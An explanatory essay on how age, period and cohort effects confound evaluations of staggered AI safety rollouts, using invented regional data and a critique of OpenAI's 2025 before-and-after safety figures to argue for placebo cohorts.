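# Age, period and cohort effects in staggered rollouts of AI safety measures, and whether placebo cohorts should be required

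## Staggered rollouts and the three ways of counting time

In a staggered rollout, different groups receive a measure on different dates and keep it from then on. Companies that run AI systems introduce many of their safety measures this way. The measure may be a filter that blocks a chatbot's harmful replies, a retrained model, an age check that gives younger users a more restricted service, or crisis routing, which directs a user who mentions suicide to a helpline or another person.

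When a safety measure reaches different groups on different dates, evaluators can judge whether it worked by comparing groups that have it with groups that do not. But harm rates also change for reasons unrelated to the measure, including the calendar date (period), the generation of the model (cohort) and how long a version has been in public use (age). Evaluators have to separate these changes from the measure's effect. One check is a placebo cohort, a group that did not receive the measure but is analysed as if it had. How far to trust a claim of success without this check depends on what evaluators can learn from the rollout dates.

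### Why safety measures arrive in stages

Some of the staging is due to law. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began predicting which accounts belong to under-18s on 20 January 2026. The European Union was to follow some weeks later "to account for regional requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system uses signals such as a user's stated age and usual hours of activity, and it limits violent role play, depictions of self-harm and similar content on accounts it predicts belong to minors. OpenAI later launched a fuller set of protections, ChatGPT for Teens. The global rollout began on 18 August, and full availability in Australia was expected on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

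American states have produced a much longer sequence. New York's law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a human relationship, took effect on 5 November 2025, and similar requirements followed in California in January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025). Operators in New York must detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to crisis services, according to another firm's summary, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* counts twelve states with such laws. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ in which products they cover and what they require of operators, so an evaluator can't quite treat the twelve dates as start dates for the same measure.

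Companies also stage rollouts by choice. OpenAI, for example, wanted to learn from the first weeks of age prediction and improve its accuracy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a feature that can alert a person chosen by the user when a conversation suggests a serious risk of suicide. The feature began rolling out in May 2026, over several weeks and only in supported regions. It is optional, so it becomes available in a region some time before most users there turn it on, if they ever do.

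Retrained models spread even more slowly, since a safer model protects only the people who use it. OpenAI generally leaves an old model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor. Safety measures also accumulate. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the August launch as building on parental controls and age prediction, among other things, so the "before" period in a study of that launch already had safeguards.

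### Cohort, period and age

Demographers met the problem of drifting rates long before anyone had a chatbot to evaluate. They sort the drift with three clocks. A cohort is the set of units that start at the same date. The period is the calendar date at which somebody measures the outcome. Age is the time elapsed since the cohort's start. One subtraction ties them together:

age = period − cohort

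A person born in 1980 who answers a survey in 2020 is 40, because year of birth (cohort) and year of survey (period) together determine age. Data alone therefore cannot divide a linear trend among age, period and cohort effects, however large the sample. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* makes this point for psychologists, and the proof is in the next section. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reports hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles on the subject and little agreement on how to do the analysis.

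Age, period and cohort stand in for the causes that vary with them and have no effect of their own. Fosse and Winship illustrate this with tuberculosis, the classic case since the epidemiologist Wade Hampton Frost analysed its death rates in 1939. The very young and the old are more susceptible, which is an age effect. Later generations grew up healthier, which is a cohort effect. Period effects came from new treatments, new diagnostic tools and changes in how doctors classified the disease, all of which reached everybody at about the same date. Changes in classification also matter when measuring AI harms. If a company replaces the program it uses to label replies as harmful, its measured harm rate will jump on that date for every group, even though the chatbot's replies haven't changed.

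### Two ways to apply the clocks to AI

In the first application, the cohort is a model version, or several versions released together. Age is the time since release, not the user's age, even when the measure under study is an age check. On 20 May 2026, for example, ChatGPT included versions of different ages. GPT-5.2, released in December, was about 23 weeks old, and GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, was about 11 weeks old. Both were available only to some users. GPT-5.5 Instant, which had replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default model on 5 May, was two weeks old.

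Harm from a model can vary with age, period and cohort. It may rise with a version's age because attackers, who look for wordings that make the model produce what it should refuse, learn that version's weaknesses over the weeks after release. A new attack that works on every model produces a period effect, as does a news event that sends many distressed people to chatbots in one week. Later versions are trained differently, and any resulting change in harm is a cohort effect.

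The release date sometimes doesn't clearly identify a model's cohort. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in late May and again in late June without changing its name, so an evaluator has to decide whether each update starts a new cohort.

Data on model versions show how easily one way of counting time can be mistaken for another. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them and counted how many papers used each model as a research tool each year. Use rises after release, peaks and then falls. The peak came 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, 3.4 years for 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. Trišović interprets this as a life cycle that shortens with each cohort.

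Adding each peak age to its release year, though, puts all five peaks between about 2023 and the middle of 2024. The figures would therefore also fit a period effect, in which new alternatives drew researchers away from every older model at roughly the same time. The data also stop at the end of 2025, when the 2023 models were only about two years old. Trišović reports that the shortening survives when models must have reached a minimum age to count, which partly addresses this problem. These data don't measure harm directly, but the number and kind of people who use a version affect how often it causes harm, and both are likely to change over its life.

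In the second application, the cohort is an adoption cohort, a set of regions that adopt a measure on the same date. Age becomes event time, the time since adoption. In the first months, engineers may tune a new filter while users learn to write around it. A new attack method is still a period effect. Cohort effects come from whatever distinguishes early adopters from late ones, such as stricter laws or a larger share of teenage users.

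Event time can be negative, since an evaluator can observe a region before it adopts a safety measure. A model version with the measure trained into it has no pre-adoption period, because the public never used that version without the measure, so an evaluator can compare it only with other versions.

The same event may also count as a new cohort in a study of versions and as a period effect in a study of regions. For example, when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all users, it added a new version to compare, and the change reached every region at once.

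Papers also differ on where event time starts. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) labels a cohort by the first period in which it has the measure. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) labels it by the last period without it, so effects begin at event time 1. Under the first convention, which is simpler for monthly data, a region that adopts in month 3 is at event time 0 in month 3 and at −1 in month 2.

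### Four invented regions

Suppose a company introduces a filter in region A in month 3, region B in month 5 and region C in month 7, and never introduces it in region D. The company counts harmful replies per 10,000 conversations in each region for eight months. Bold figures mark the months with the filter.

| Region | Adopts in | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 8 |
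|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 3 | 34 | 32 | **30** | **28** | **26** | **24** | **22** | **20** |
| B | month 5 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 | **30** | **28** | **26** | **24** |
| C | month 7 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 | **30** | **28** |
| D | never | 46 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 |

The numbers in this table are invented. Harm falls by 2 a month everywhere, with or without the filter, so the filter has no effect and any estimated effect is an error.

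Every region has eight months of data, but the regions cover different event times. A runs from −2 to 5, B from −4 to 3 and C from −6 to 1. Only the four event times from −2 to 1 include all three regions, and from event time 4 onwards only A remains. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) points out that this happens in every staggered rollout with a fixed observation window. In real data, an average curve over event time can therefore bend just because regions enter and leave the average. The paper recommends plotting each adoption cohort's own outcomes over time beside the average.

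### The missing outcome and how to fill it in

The filter's effect on region A in month 6 is the difference between the rate A had, which was 24, and the rate it would have had without the filter. Statisticians call both rates potential outcomes. Nobody can observe the second rate, and we know it is also 24 here only because the example is invented.

With staggered dates each region has more than two potential outcomes. Faletto (2023), in *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions*, writes one for every cohort to which a unit might have belonged. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) likewise starts from the adoption date instead of a simple on or off. The extra detail has a use, because a filter in its fourth month may work better or worse than a filter in its first. Write Y(g) for a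 region's outcome in month t if it adopts in month g, and Y(never) for its outcome in the same month if it never adopts. The effect for cohort g in month t is then

effect(g, t) = average of [Y(g) − Y(never)] over the regions in cohort g.

*Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines the effect this way, then uses fixed weights to combine the separate effects into one figure for the whole policy or one for each event time.

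Difference-in-differences is the usual way to estimate what would have happened without adoption. The evaluator takes the change over time in a region that adopted and subtracts the change over the same dates in a region that had not. Between months 2 and 4, region A fell from 32 to 28 and region D fell from 44 to 40, a change of −4 in each. The estimate is −4 − (−4) = 0, which is correct.

The estimate is correct because the example satisfies parallel trends, the assumption that without the measure all regions would have changed by the same amount. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) expresses the outcome without the measure as a constant for the group plus a constant for the period. In the example, the region's constant is its starting rate, 34 for A and 46 for D, and the month's constant is 0, −2, −4 and so on. Subtracting month 2 from month 4 within a region removes the region's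 constant, so the regions may start at quite different levels. Subtracting D's change from A's then removes the months' constants, leaving only the effect of the filter. The estimate is biased if something else changes the outcome in one region but not the other, such as a local news event or a group of attackers who work in one language.

The method also needs an untreated region for comparison. Region D provides one in every month, and without it no untreated region would remain from month 7 on.

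A second assumption, no anticipation, says that a measure has no effect before its adoption. This might fail under the companion laws, because operators knew New York's date in advance, and one that installed its detection system in October would have changed its "before" data. *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Differences* lets the evaluator allow for effects up to a chosen number of periods before adoption, but those periods can then no longer serve as a baseline. If the filter could act one month early, region C keeps months 1 to 5 as its baseline. Region A keeps only month 1, and the paper's method needs at least two baseline months, so A drops out. The paper also assumes no spillovers, meaning that one region's filter does not change the harm in another region. That would fail if attackers blocked in A moved to accounts in D.

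Evaluators often check for problems in the months before adoption. If a gap opens between A and D in those months, it cannot be the ordinary effect of the filter, because A does not have the filter yet. The gap could come from anticipation or from trends that were never parallel, which is why *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* treats the two together.

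A placebo cohort makes this kind of looking a deliberate test. The evaluator picks units that did not receive the measure at some date and runs the same analysis as if they had, so any estimated effect is error. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* takes its placebo estimates from changes among adopters before their adoption dates. Untreated regions can also serve as placebos, and a later section compares the kinds of placebo.

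In the example, a placebo test could treat D as if it had adopted in month 5 and compare it with C, which has no filter until month 7. From month 4 to month 6, D goes from 40 to 36 and C from 36 to 32, so the placebo effect is zero. If D had instead fallen by 9 over those months for some local reason, the estimate would be a reduction of 5 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations from a filter that D never had. An estimate of the same size from a region with a real filter would then deserve little confidence.

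## What the rollout dates make impossible to estimate

The comparison with region D worked because D never got the filter. Many rollouts have no such region because the law or the company eventually extends the measure to everyone, and in a study of model versions every version has a release date. In these studies, some effects cannot be estimated, however much data there is. The dates alone determine which ones, so an evaluator can list them before counting any harmful replies.

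### Three slopes and one subtraction

Suppose age, period and cohort each make a separate contribution to the harm rate, and the contributions add up. Each contribution has a slope, which is its steady change per month, and a curved part, which is whatever remains after removing the slope. Then

harm = constant + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort + curved parts

where α, π and γ are the three slopes. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, show why the slopes are out of reach. Take any number v, add it to α and to γ, and subtract it from π. Predicted harm changes by

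v × age − v × period + v × cohort = v × (age − period + cohort).

Age equals period minus cohort, so the bracket is zero for every version in every month, and the new slopes give exactly the same predictions as the old ones.

Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, gives an example in which slopes of 1, 1 and 1 for age, period and cohort predict the same outcomes as slopes of 0, 2 and 0, or 2, 0 and 2. An analyst could therefore find a large age effect, a small one or none from the same data.

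The sign of a slope can also change. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, construct an outcome whose age, period and cohort slopes are 3, 0 and 1 if the analyst sets the period slope to zero, and 0, 3 and −2 if the analyst sets the age slope to zero. If the outcome were the harm rate of model versions, the first set of slopes would mean that versions get worse after release and that each new version starts out slightly worse than the last. The second would mean that conditions are getting worse for all versions and that newer versions are safer. A company could report either result from the same data, because both fit equally well.

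We can still estimate two sums, age plus period (α + π) and cohort plus period (γ + π), because v cancels out of them. Evaluators routinely measure both. Following one version from month to month measures α + π, since the version ages as calendar time passes. Comparing successive versions in their first month measures γ + π, since later versions reach their first month at a later date. A snapshot of all versions on one day measures α − γ, the difference between the two sums. In Fannon and Nielsen's example, γ + π is 1 and α + π is 3 on both readings. Because α + π is positive, harm cannot be falling with both age and calendar time. If outside knowledge limits one slope, the sums also limit the other two, and a later section uses this to bound an effect.

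The data also determine curvature, which Fannon and Nielsen measure with second differences, the change from one month to the next minus the change a month earlier. Adding v to a slope adds v to both changes, so the difference between them stays the same. A sudden event therefore shows up in the second differences whatever v is. Their example is a 2006 study by McKenzie, which used the abrupt break in household consumption to measure the effect of Mexico's peso crisis. A filter that cut harm by a fifth in its first month would cause the same kind of break. But if engineers tuned the filter to remove a little more harm every month, its effect would be a slope, which the data do not determine.

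Gentle curves are harder to interpret than breaks. Bell points out that a U-shape that remains after removing an unknown slope could be a real U or a slight bend in a steep line. For example, harm that falls after release and then rises can have the same curved part as harm that keeps falling at a slowing rate.

A company can still predict harm, and forecast next month's by extending the trends, without knowing how much age, period and cohort each contribute. It cannot use the same model to forecast what harm would be without the filter, because that depends on how the slopes are divided among the three. These conclusions assume that the three contributions add together. If age matters more in some periods than in others, the model needs interaction terms, and each one leaves one more quantity undetermined, according to Fosse and Winship.

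### The same problem in event studies

Event studies, which are common in economics, estimate a separate effect for each event time, before and after adoption. The identity linking age, period and cohort applies to them too, with event time in place of age. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2023) examines a regression with one constant per unit, one per period and one effect per event time. The last period before adoption, event time −1, is the baseline, with its effect set to zero. Effects at earlier event times are called leads, and effects from adoption onwards are called lags.

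Their Proposition 1 covers the case in which every unit eventually adopts and the regression includes all the leads and lags. Write τ(h) for the effect at event time h. Then for any number k, the path

τ(h) + k × (h + 1)

fits the data exactly as well as τ(h) does, once the other constants adjust. (The "+ 1" keeps the baseline at zero.) A straight line in event time is just a straight line in the calendar minus a fixed amount for each region, and the regression already has constants that can absorb both.

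Regions A, B and C, taken without D, are an example. In all three, harm was 32 in the month before adoption, 30 in the month of adoption and 28 in the month after. The true explanation is that harm fell by 2 a month in every region and the filter did nothing. A second explanation fits all 24 figures equally well. In it, the calendar has no effect, the regions do not differ, and harm depends only on time from adoption, with a value of 30 − 2h at event time h. Other values of k give further explanations, and each row below reproduces all 24 figures.

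| k | Calendar trend per month | Effect of filter in month of adoption | Effect five months later | Underlying gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | +1 | +6 | 6 |
| 0 (true) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −6 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −12 | 0 |

If k = −2, the filter cut region A from 32 to 20 by month 8, a drop of more than a third. If k = +1, it raised the same region from 14 to 20. Going from the true row to k = −2 is the earlier manoeuvre with v = −2, which changes the age slope from 0 to −2, the period slope from −2 to 0 and the cohort slope from 2 to 0.

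The account with k = −2 implies that the filter has an effect before it is adopted. In this account, Region C starts 10 above its baseline, six months before adoption, because of a filter it does not yet have. The assumption of no anticipation rules this out. Under that assumption, the regions still waiting for the filter show the calendar trend directly through month 6, the last month in which C is without it.

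Region D would settle the matter another way, since event time cannot explain its decline. But the answer would then depend entirely on D. If D had fallen by 3 a month for some local reason, the regression would have given k = +1, and a filter that does nothing would appear to add six harmful replies per 10,000 conversations after five months.

Software can hide the problem. When a statistical package cannot separate the constants, it may drop some of them arbitrarily and still print a full set of estimates. If it dropped the constants for months 7 and 8 here, it would in effect treat those months as equal to month 1 and print the account with k = −2. The leads would slope down from 10 to 0, and a reader would probably conclude that parallel trends had failed, although the trends in these data are exactly parallel. Borusyak and colleagues met the problem in real data on how American households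 spent their tax rebates, where the estimated path depended heavily on which leads they dropped.

The smallest fix is usually to set one more lead to zero. This is hard to defend, because it assumes no anticipation one month and, say, six months before adoption but allows it in the months between. Borusyak and colleagues recommend imposing no anticipation and parallel trends in full, where the evaluator has reason to believe them, and testing them separately. Their imputation estimator, explained in a later section, follows this advice.

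### Start dates with a common spacing

Regions A, B and C create a second ambiguity because they adopt two months apart. All three adopt in odd-numbered months, so event times 0, 2 and 4 also fall in odd-numbered months. If harm dipped in those months, the data could not distinguish a calendar pattern from a filter that works every other month. Such a filter is unrealistic, but the regression allows for it, so the estimated effects can zigzag solely because of the schedule.

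Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, works out the general rule using survey panels, in which the same people answer the same questions repeatedly and earlier interviews may change their later answers. New groups join the panel at different dates, and time since joining is the equivalent of age. The algebra is the same for model versions with different release dates.

The evaluator can do the calculation from the rollout schedule alone. The first step is to make a table, called the design matrix, with a row for each combination of cohort and month that the study will observe and a column for each constant in the model. There is one constant for each month, cohort and age, except those used as baselines. Each cell holds a 1 if the constant applies to that row and a 0 otherwise. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent combinations of constants that the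 data can determine. The number of columns minus the rank is the number of independent ways to change the constants without changing any prediction.

By Okubo's Theorem 1, a weighted sum of age effects is identified exactly when none of those directions changes it. An evaluator can check this before any data arrive.

For regions A, B and C over eight months, the matrix has 24 rows, 21 columns and a rank of 19, so two patterns in the effects cannot be estimated, the straight line of Proposition 1 and the every-other-month pattern. Adding region D makes both estimable. Without D, moving B's adoption from month 5 to month 4 would make the every-other-month pattern estimable.

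"Stride" is Okubo's term for the largest whole number that divides all the gaps between start dates. The straight-line trend cannot be estimated under any schedule of this kind, and a stride of d adds d − 1 repeating patterns that also cannot be estimated, provided the study follows some cohort for long enough.

For AI, this is likely to matter when versions are released on a regular schedule. Suppose a company releases versions in January, May and September, a stride of 4, and an evaluator follows all three through December. Three months after release is always April, August or December. If harm is high in those months, the cause could be the calendar, or it could be something that happens to each version three months after release and every four months from then on. The evaluator cannot tell whether harm falls faster in the first month after release than in the second. The evaluator can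 still compare changes over whole strides, such as whether harm changed more in a version's second four months than in its first four. By Okubo's formula, this schedule leaves four directions open, whereas releasing the second version in April instead of May would leave only one.

Okubo's example is a Japanese panel whose cohorts joined in waves 1, 5 and 13 and stayed until wave 19. Its design matrix has 41 rows, 39 columns and a rank of 35, so here too the coefficients can change in four independent directions without changing the fitted values.

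Irregular dates are not always enough, because the last cohort also needs some follow-up. In another of Okubo's examples, cohorts start in periods 1, 4 and 8, which gives a stride of 1. If observation stops in period 8, three directions still can't be estimated, because the last cohort has only one period of data. Each of the next two periods of follow-up makes one more direction possible to estimate, leaving only the straight line. An evaluator who publishes just after the latest release has much the same problem.

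Cohorts must also overlap in time. Okubo considers three cohorts that start in periods 1, 4 and 6, each observed for two periods, so that no two share a date. The model has nine constants but only six observations, so the constants can vary in three independent directions without changing the fit. A company that withdrew each model before releasing the next would produce data like this. OpenAI usually keeps an old model available for 90 days, which helps avoid this problem.

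The repeating patterns were known before Okubo, who does not claim to have discovered them. Statisticians had described them by 1979 for tables that record deaths by single year but group ages into wider bands, and Holford warned in 2006 that an analyst could mistake such a pattern for a real cycle. Okubo adds a way to find out what a particular schedule makes impossible to estimate. Extra data called negative controls, which the section on placebo cohorts discusses, can make it possible to estimate the straight-line trend but not the repeating patterns.

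### Fixes that choose an answer automatically

People sorted death rates by age, date and year of birth long before they had a model for it. German demographers were charting such data in the 1860s, according to Fosse and Winship. Sociologists took up the subject in the 1950s and 1960s, and one of the most influential, Norman Ryder, argued in 1965 that a society can change a great deal without any individual changing, because new generations replace old ones. Similarly, the average rate of AI harms can fall while every version stays as harmful as it was, because users move to newer, less harmful ones.

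In 1973 Mason and colleagues gave the model its standard form, with a constant for every age, period and cohort, and suggested a method for working around the missing slope. Researchers have since proposed many others. All of these methods add an assumption, and they differ mainly in how easy that assumption is to see.

The most common fix is to leave age, period or cohort out of the model, which assumes that the omitted effect has zero slope and no curvature. Fosse and Winship point out that the data can test the assumption of no curvature, because curvature is identified, but that researchers rarely run the test. Passing it does not show that the slope is zero.

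The method from 1973 keeps all three clocks but sets two neighbouring categories equal. In the example of the regions, an analyst might choose months 1 and 2, which really differ by only 2 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. If the calendar effect is a straight line, setting them equal flattens the whole line and gives k = −2. By month 8, the error in the filter's estimated effect on region A has grown to 12 replies per 10,000. Rodgers, an early critic, called constraints of this kind "exquisitely precise". Every choice of pair fits the data equally well, so the analyst cannot detect a poor choice from the fit.

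Bell shows that merging two adjacent ages has the same effect, and sorting birth years into broad generations can too. Such constraints are defensible when the analyst has a reason for them. Mason and Smith, for example, relied on theory about tuberculosis when they treated children aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 as having equal risk.

#### The intrinsic estimator

The intrinsic estimator makes the choice by formula. Kupper and colleagues proposed the calculation in 1985, and Yang and co-authors gave it its name in 2004. From all the solutions that fit equally well, it picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Applied to just the three slopes in the example of the regions, this rule gives −1.33 for age, −0.67 for period and 0.67 for cohort. The true slopes are 0, −2 and 2. So the rule would credit a useless filter with removing another 1.33 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations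 every month. (The full estimator works with a constant for each category, so its answer also depends on how many categories there are.)

Critics of the intrinsic estimator have focused on coding, the choice of a zero point for the category constants. Zero can be the average of all categories (effect coding) or one chosen category (dummy coding). In an ordinary regression this choice only shifts the numbers. The intrinsic estimator picks the smallest solution, which depends on where zero is, so the choice matters more. Luo, Hodges and colleagues (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, tried three codings on three data sets and got diverging trends.

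te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016), in *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends*, did something similar with a published study of American death rates from 1959 to 2009. Under effect coding, which the study had used, mortality among women fell strongly from one cohort to the next and showed no clear period trend. Under dummy coding, the cohorts differed little and the period trend was strongly downward. Both versions predicted exactly the same death rates. The original study had also defended the estimator with simulations, but it had generated the simulated data from the estimator's own results. As te Grotenhuis and colleagues observe, any method would pass that test.

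The defenders replied in *Playing With the Rules and Making Misleading Statements* (2016), by the sociologist Kenneth Land and co-authors. They argue that effect coding is part of the intrinsic estimator's definition, so results under another coding are not results of that estimator. When they kept effect coding but changed the omitted category in an analysis of American women's mortality, the estimates changed by less than the sampling error. They say they have always stated the constraint openly, and they advise against applying the method blindly. In *Misunderstandings, Mischaracterizations, and the Problematic Choice of a Specific Instance* (2013), Yang and Land had already denied regarding it as a "holy grail" or "magic bullet".

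The reply is persuasive about how to calculate the estimator, but fixing the coding gives an evaluator no reason to think that the real causes of harm follow the smallest-squares rule. The safeguard that Land and co-authors recommend would not have helped in the example of the regions either. They advise plotting the data first, then checking whether a model with only one or two of the clocks fits well enough, and using all three only if it does not. In regions A, B and C, a single line in event time fits perfectly, even though the true model is more complex, with a calendar trend and a separate level for each region. An evaluator following the procedure would stop at the single line and attribute the entire decline to the filter.

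The method is still routinely used. *Trends in incidence and mortality of lung cancer and age-period-cohort model analysis*, a 2026 study of the Chinese city of Zibo, used it to "solve" the dependency. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C*, also from 2026, describes its estimates as free of the arbitrary constraints of older methods.

#### Hierarchical models

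Hierarchical models treat the period and cohort effects as random draws centred on zero, which pulls the estimates towards zero. They tend to flatten the cohort slope, and Fosse and Winship found this for outcomes as different as trust in other people and vocabulary. In the regions example, a flat cohort slope implies k = −2. In a study of model versions, it would lead researchers to report that newer versions are no safer than older ones, whether or not that is true.

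Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, tested how often such methods recover slopes chosen in advance. A random-effects model, which resembles the hierarchical one, succeeded in 4 of 13 cases. So did ridge regression, which Matsumoto treats as equivalent to the intrinsic estimator. The methods failed because they shrank the cohort slopes towards zero. Both penalise squared effects, and ten ages and ten periods make nineteen cohorts. If the penalties are otherwise equal, the same slope is therefore penalised almost seven times as heavily across cohorts as across periods.

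A third method, which penalises jumps between neighbouring categories instead, succeeded in 10 cases. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because Matsumoto added a zigzag to the age, period or cohort effect whenever that effect had a slope, and never otherwise. The curved parts therefore gave a clue to the slopes, and real harm data may not contain such a clue.

#### Measuring the causes

The sociologist Norval Glenn described the search for a purely statistical solution as repeated attempts "to do something that is logically impossible". Fosse and Winship describe an approach that adds new information by replacing age, period or cohort with measurements of what causes its effect. Suppose harm rises with a version's age only because attackers publish more prompts that defeat it. A count of those prompts could then replace age, which would identify the period and cohort slopes. The evaluator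 must assume that age affects harm in no other way. The data can partly test this, because any curvature in age that remains after including the count points to a missing cause. The approach fails if the count rises in a straight line with age, because the count then adds no information beyond age.

### A checklist for the dates

1. List the start date of every version or region, and the first and last month in which the study will observe it. Mark any region that will never adopt the measure.
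2. Find the largest whole number that divides all the gaps between start dates. If it is more than 1 and the dates are still open, move one of them.
3. Build the design matrix, subtract its rank from its number of columns, and list the open directions. Okubo provides a function for the statistical language R, design_rank(), that does this for models with age, period and cohort.
4. Write the effect of interest as a weighted sum of the constants, for instance harm three months after adoption minus harm in the month before. If any open direction changes that sum, a larger sample will not help.
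5. For each open direction that matters, write down the assumption that will close it and the reason for believing it, before looking at any outcomes. "Operators could not have known the date in advance" is a reason. A constant that the software happened to drop is not.
6. When the data arrive, report the two identified sums and the curvature first, and then the results that depend on step 5.

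## Reading before-and-after claims about safety updates

An evaluator who can still set the rollout dates has some control over what the data will show, but readers of published claims usually have none. They see a harm rate from before a safety update and a lower rate from after it, with no comparison group that didn't receive the update.

The invented regions show that such a drop can prove little, even when it repeats. This table gives the average number of harmful replies per 10,000 conversations before and after each region got its filter.

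| Region | Average before the filter | Average with the filter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 (months 1–2) | 25 (months 3–8) | 8 |
| B | 35 (months 1–4) | 27 (months 5–8) | 8 |
| C | 37 (months 1–6) | 29 (months 7–8) | 8 |

In this example, the filter has no effect. Three regions adopted it on three different dates, and each time harm fell by exactly 8, or more than a fifth, because of the calendar trend. A company could present these drops as one result and two replications.

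The drops match because harm falls at a steady rate, so its average over any period equals the rate at the middle of that period. In an eight-month study, the midpoints of the periods before and after adoption are four months apart, whatever the adoption date. At 2 per month, harm falls by 8 between them. Region D, which never had the filter, also drops by 8 wherever the evaluator splits its eight months. In general, a steady trend of b per month adds b × T/2 to a before-and-after comparison over T months, so a study twice as long has twice the error.

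Staggered dates give some protection against mistaking a one-off event for the filter's effect. For example, a news story in month 5 can't have caused a sudden drop in region A in month 3. Shortening the comparison to the last month without the filter and the first month with it also reduces the error, from 8 to 2, but would miss most of the benefit of a filter that improves gradually.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

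On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that replies falling short of the company's standards had become 65 to 80% less common, and offered three kinds of evidence. These figures describe the model's replies, not what happened to the users.

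| | Live conversations | Clinicians' ratings | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% fewer undesired replies | 39% fewer | 27% acceptable before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% before, 97% after |

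The figures from live conversations appear to be before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI mentions no group of users who kept the August version into October, so the date changed along with the model. The two versions may also have been different ages when they were measured. The August version was seven weeks old when the update replaced it, and the October version was just over three weeks old when the figures came out.

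OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Break reminders alone might lower the rate if they cut short the long conversations in which models are more likely to go wrong. Rerouting changes which conversations each model receives. For self-harm and suicide, OpenAI links the 65% fall to both the extra safeguards and the improved model. For the other two topics, it credits only the model update, although these safeguards could have affected those conversations too.

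These conversations are also rare, so the rate is sensitive to how OpenAI finds them. The company estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

Suppose a detection system flags 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are real emergencies, and the model mishandles 100 of those and none of the rest. The measured failure rate is 10%. If engineers loosen the system so that it flags 2,000 conversations, including the same 200 emergencies, the rate falls to 5% even though the model hasn't changed. There is no sign that this happened in October 2025, but OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can move its numbers significantly, and it doesn't say whether it used the same detection system for both versions of the model.

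The clinicians' ratings depend much less on calendar time. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, so a change in ChatGPT's users between August and October could not have produced the result. But the reductions of 39, 52 and 42% compare the October model with GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. They therefore include everything OpenAI changed between GPT-4o and the August GPT-5, and can't show how much the October update added. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and OpenAI does not report whether they knew which model had written each reply.

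The fixed tests isolate the effect of the October update best, because they run both versions on the same conversations, use the same grading rules, and involve no users whose behaviour could change over time. Any difference beyond chance is therefore a cohort effect, meaning a difference between the versions, but its size depends heavily on where the test conversations came from.

### Tests built from earlier failures

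OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety document published with the model. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. But it also tends to exaggerate the next model's improvement. One reason is regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for their extreme results give less extreme results, on average, when measured again.

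Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot, whose answers vary from run to run, on 1,000 conversations. The chatbot fails 80% of the time in 100 hard conversations and 10% of the time in the other 900, so its overall failure rate is 17%. If the evaluator runs each conversation once and keeps the failures as a test set, the set will contain on average 80 hard conversations and 90 easy ones.

| Model | Acceptable replies on the 170 test conversations | Failures on all 1,000 conversations |
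|---|---|---|
| Old model, in the run that picked the test set | 0% | 17% |
| Old model, run again | 57% | 17% |
| New model, equally weak but in different places | 83% | 17% |

When the old model runs again, it fails about 64 of the 80 hard conversations and 9 of the 90 easy ones, so it now passes 57%. A different 100 conversations, scattered at random, are hard for the new model, so it fails 17% of the test set, as it would of any other. An evaluator who compared the two models on this test would report a gain of 26 points, although neither is safer.

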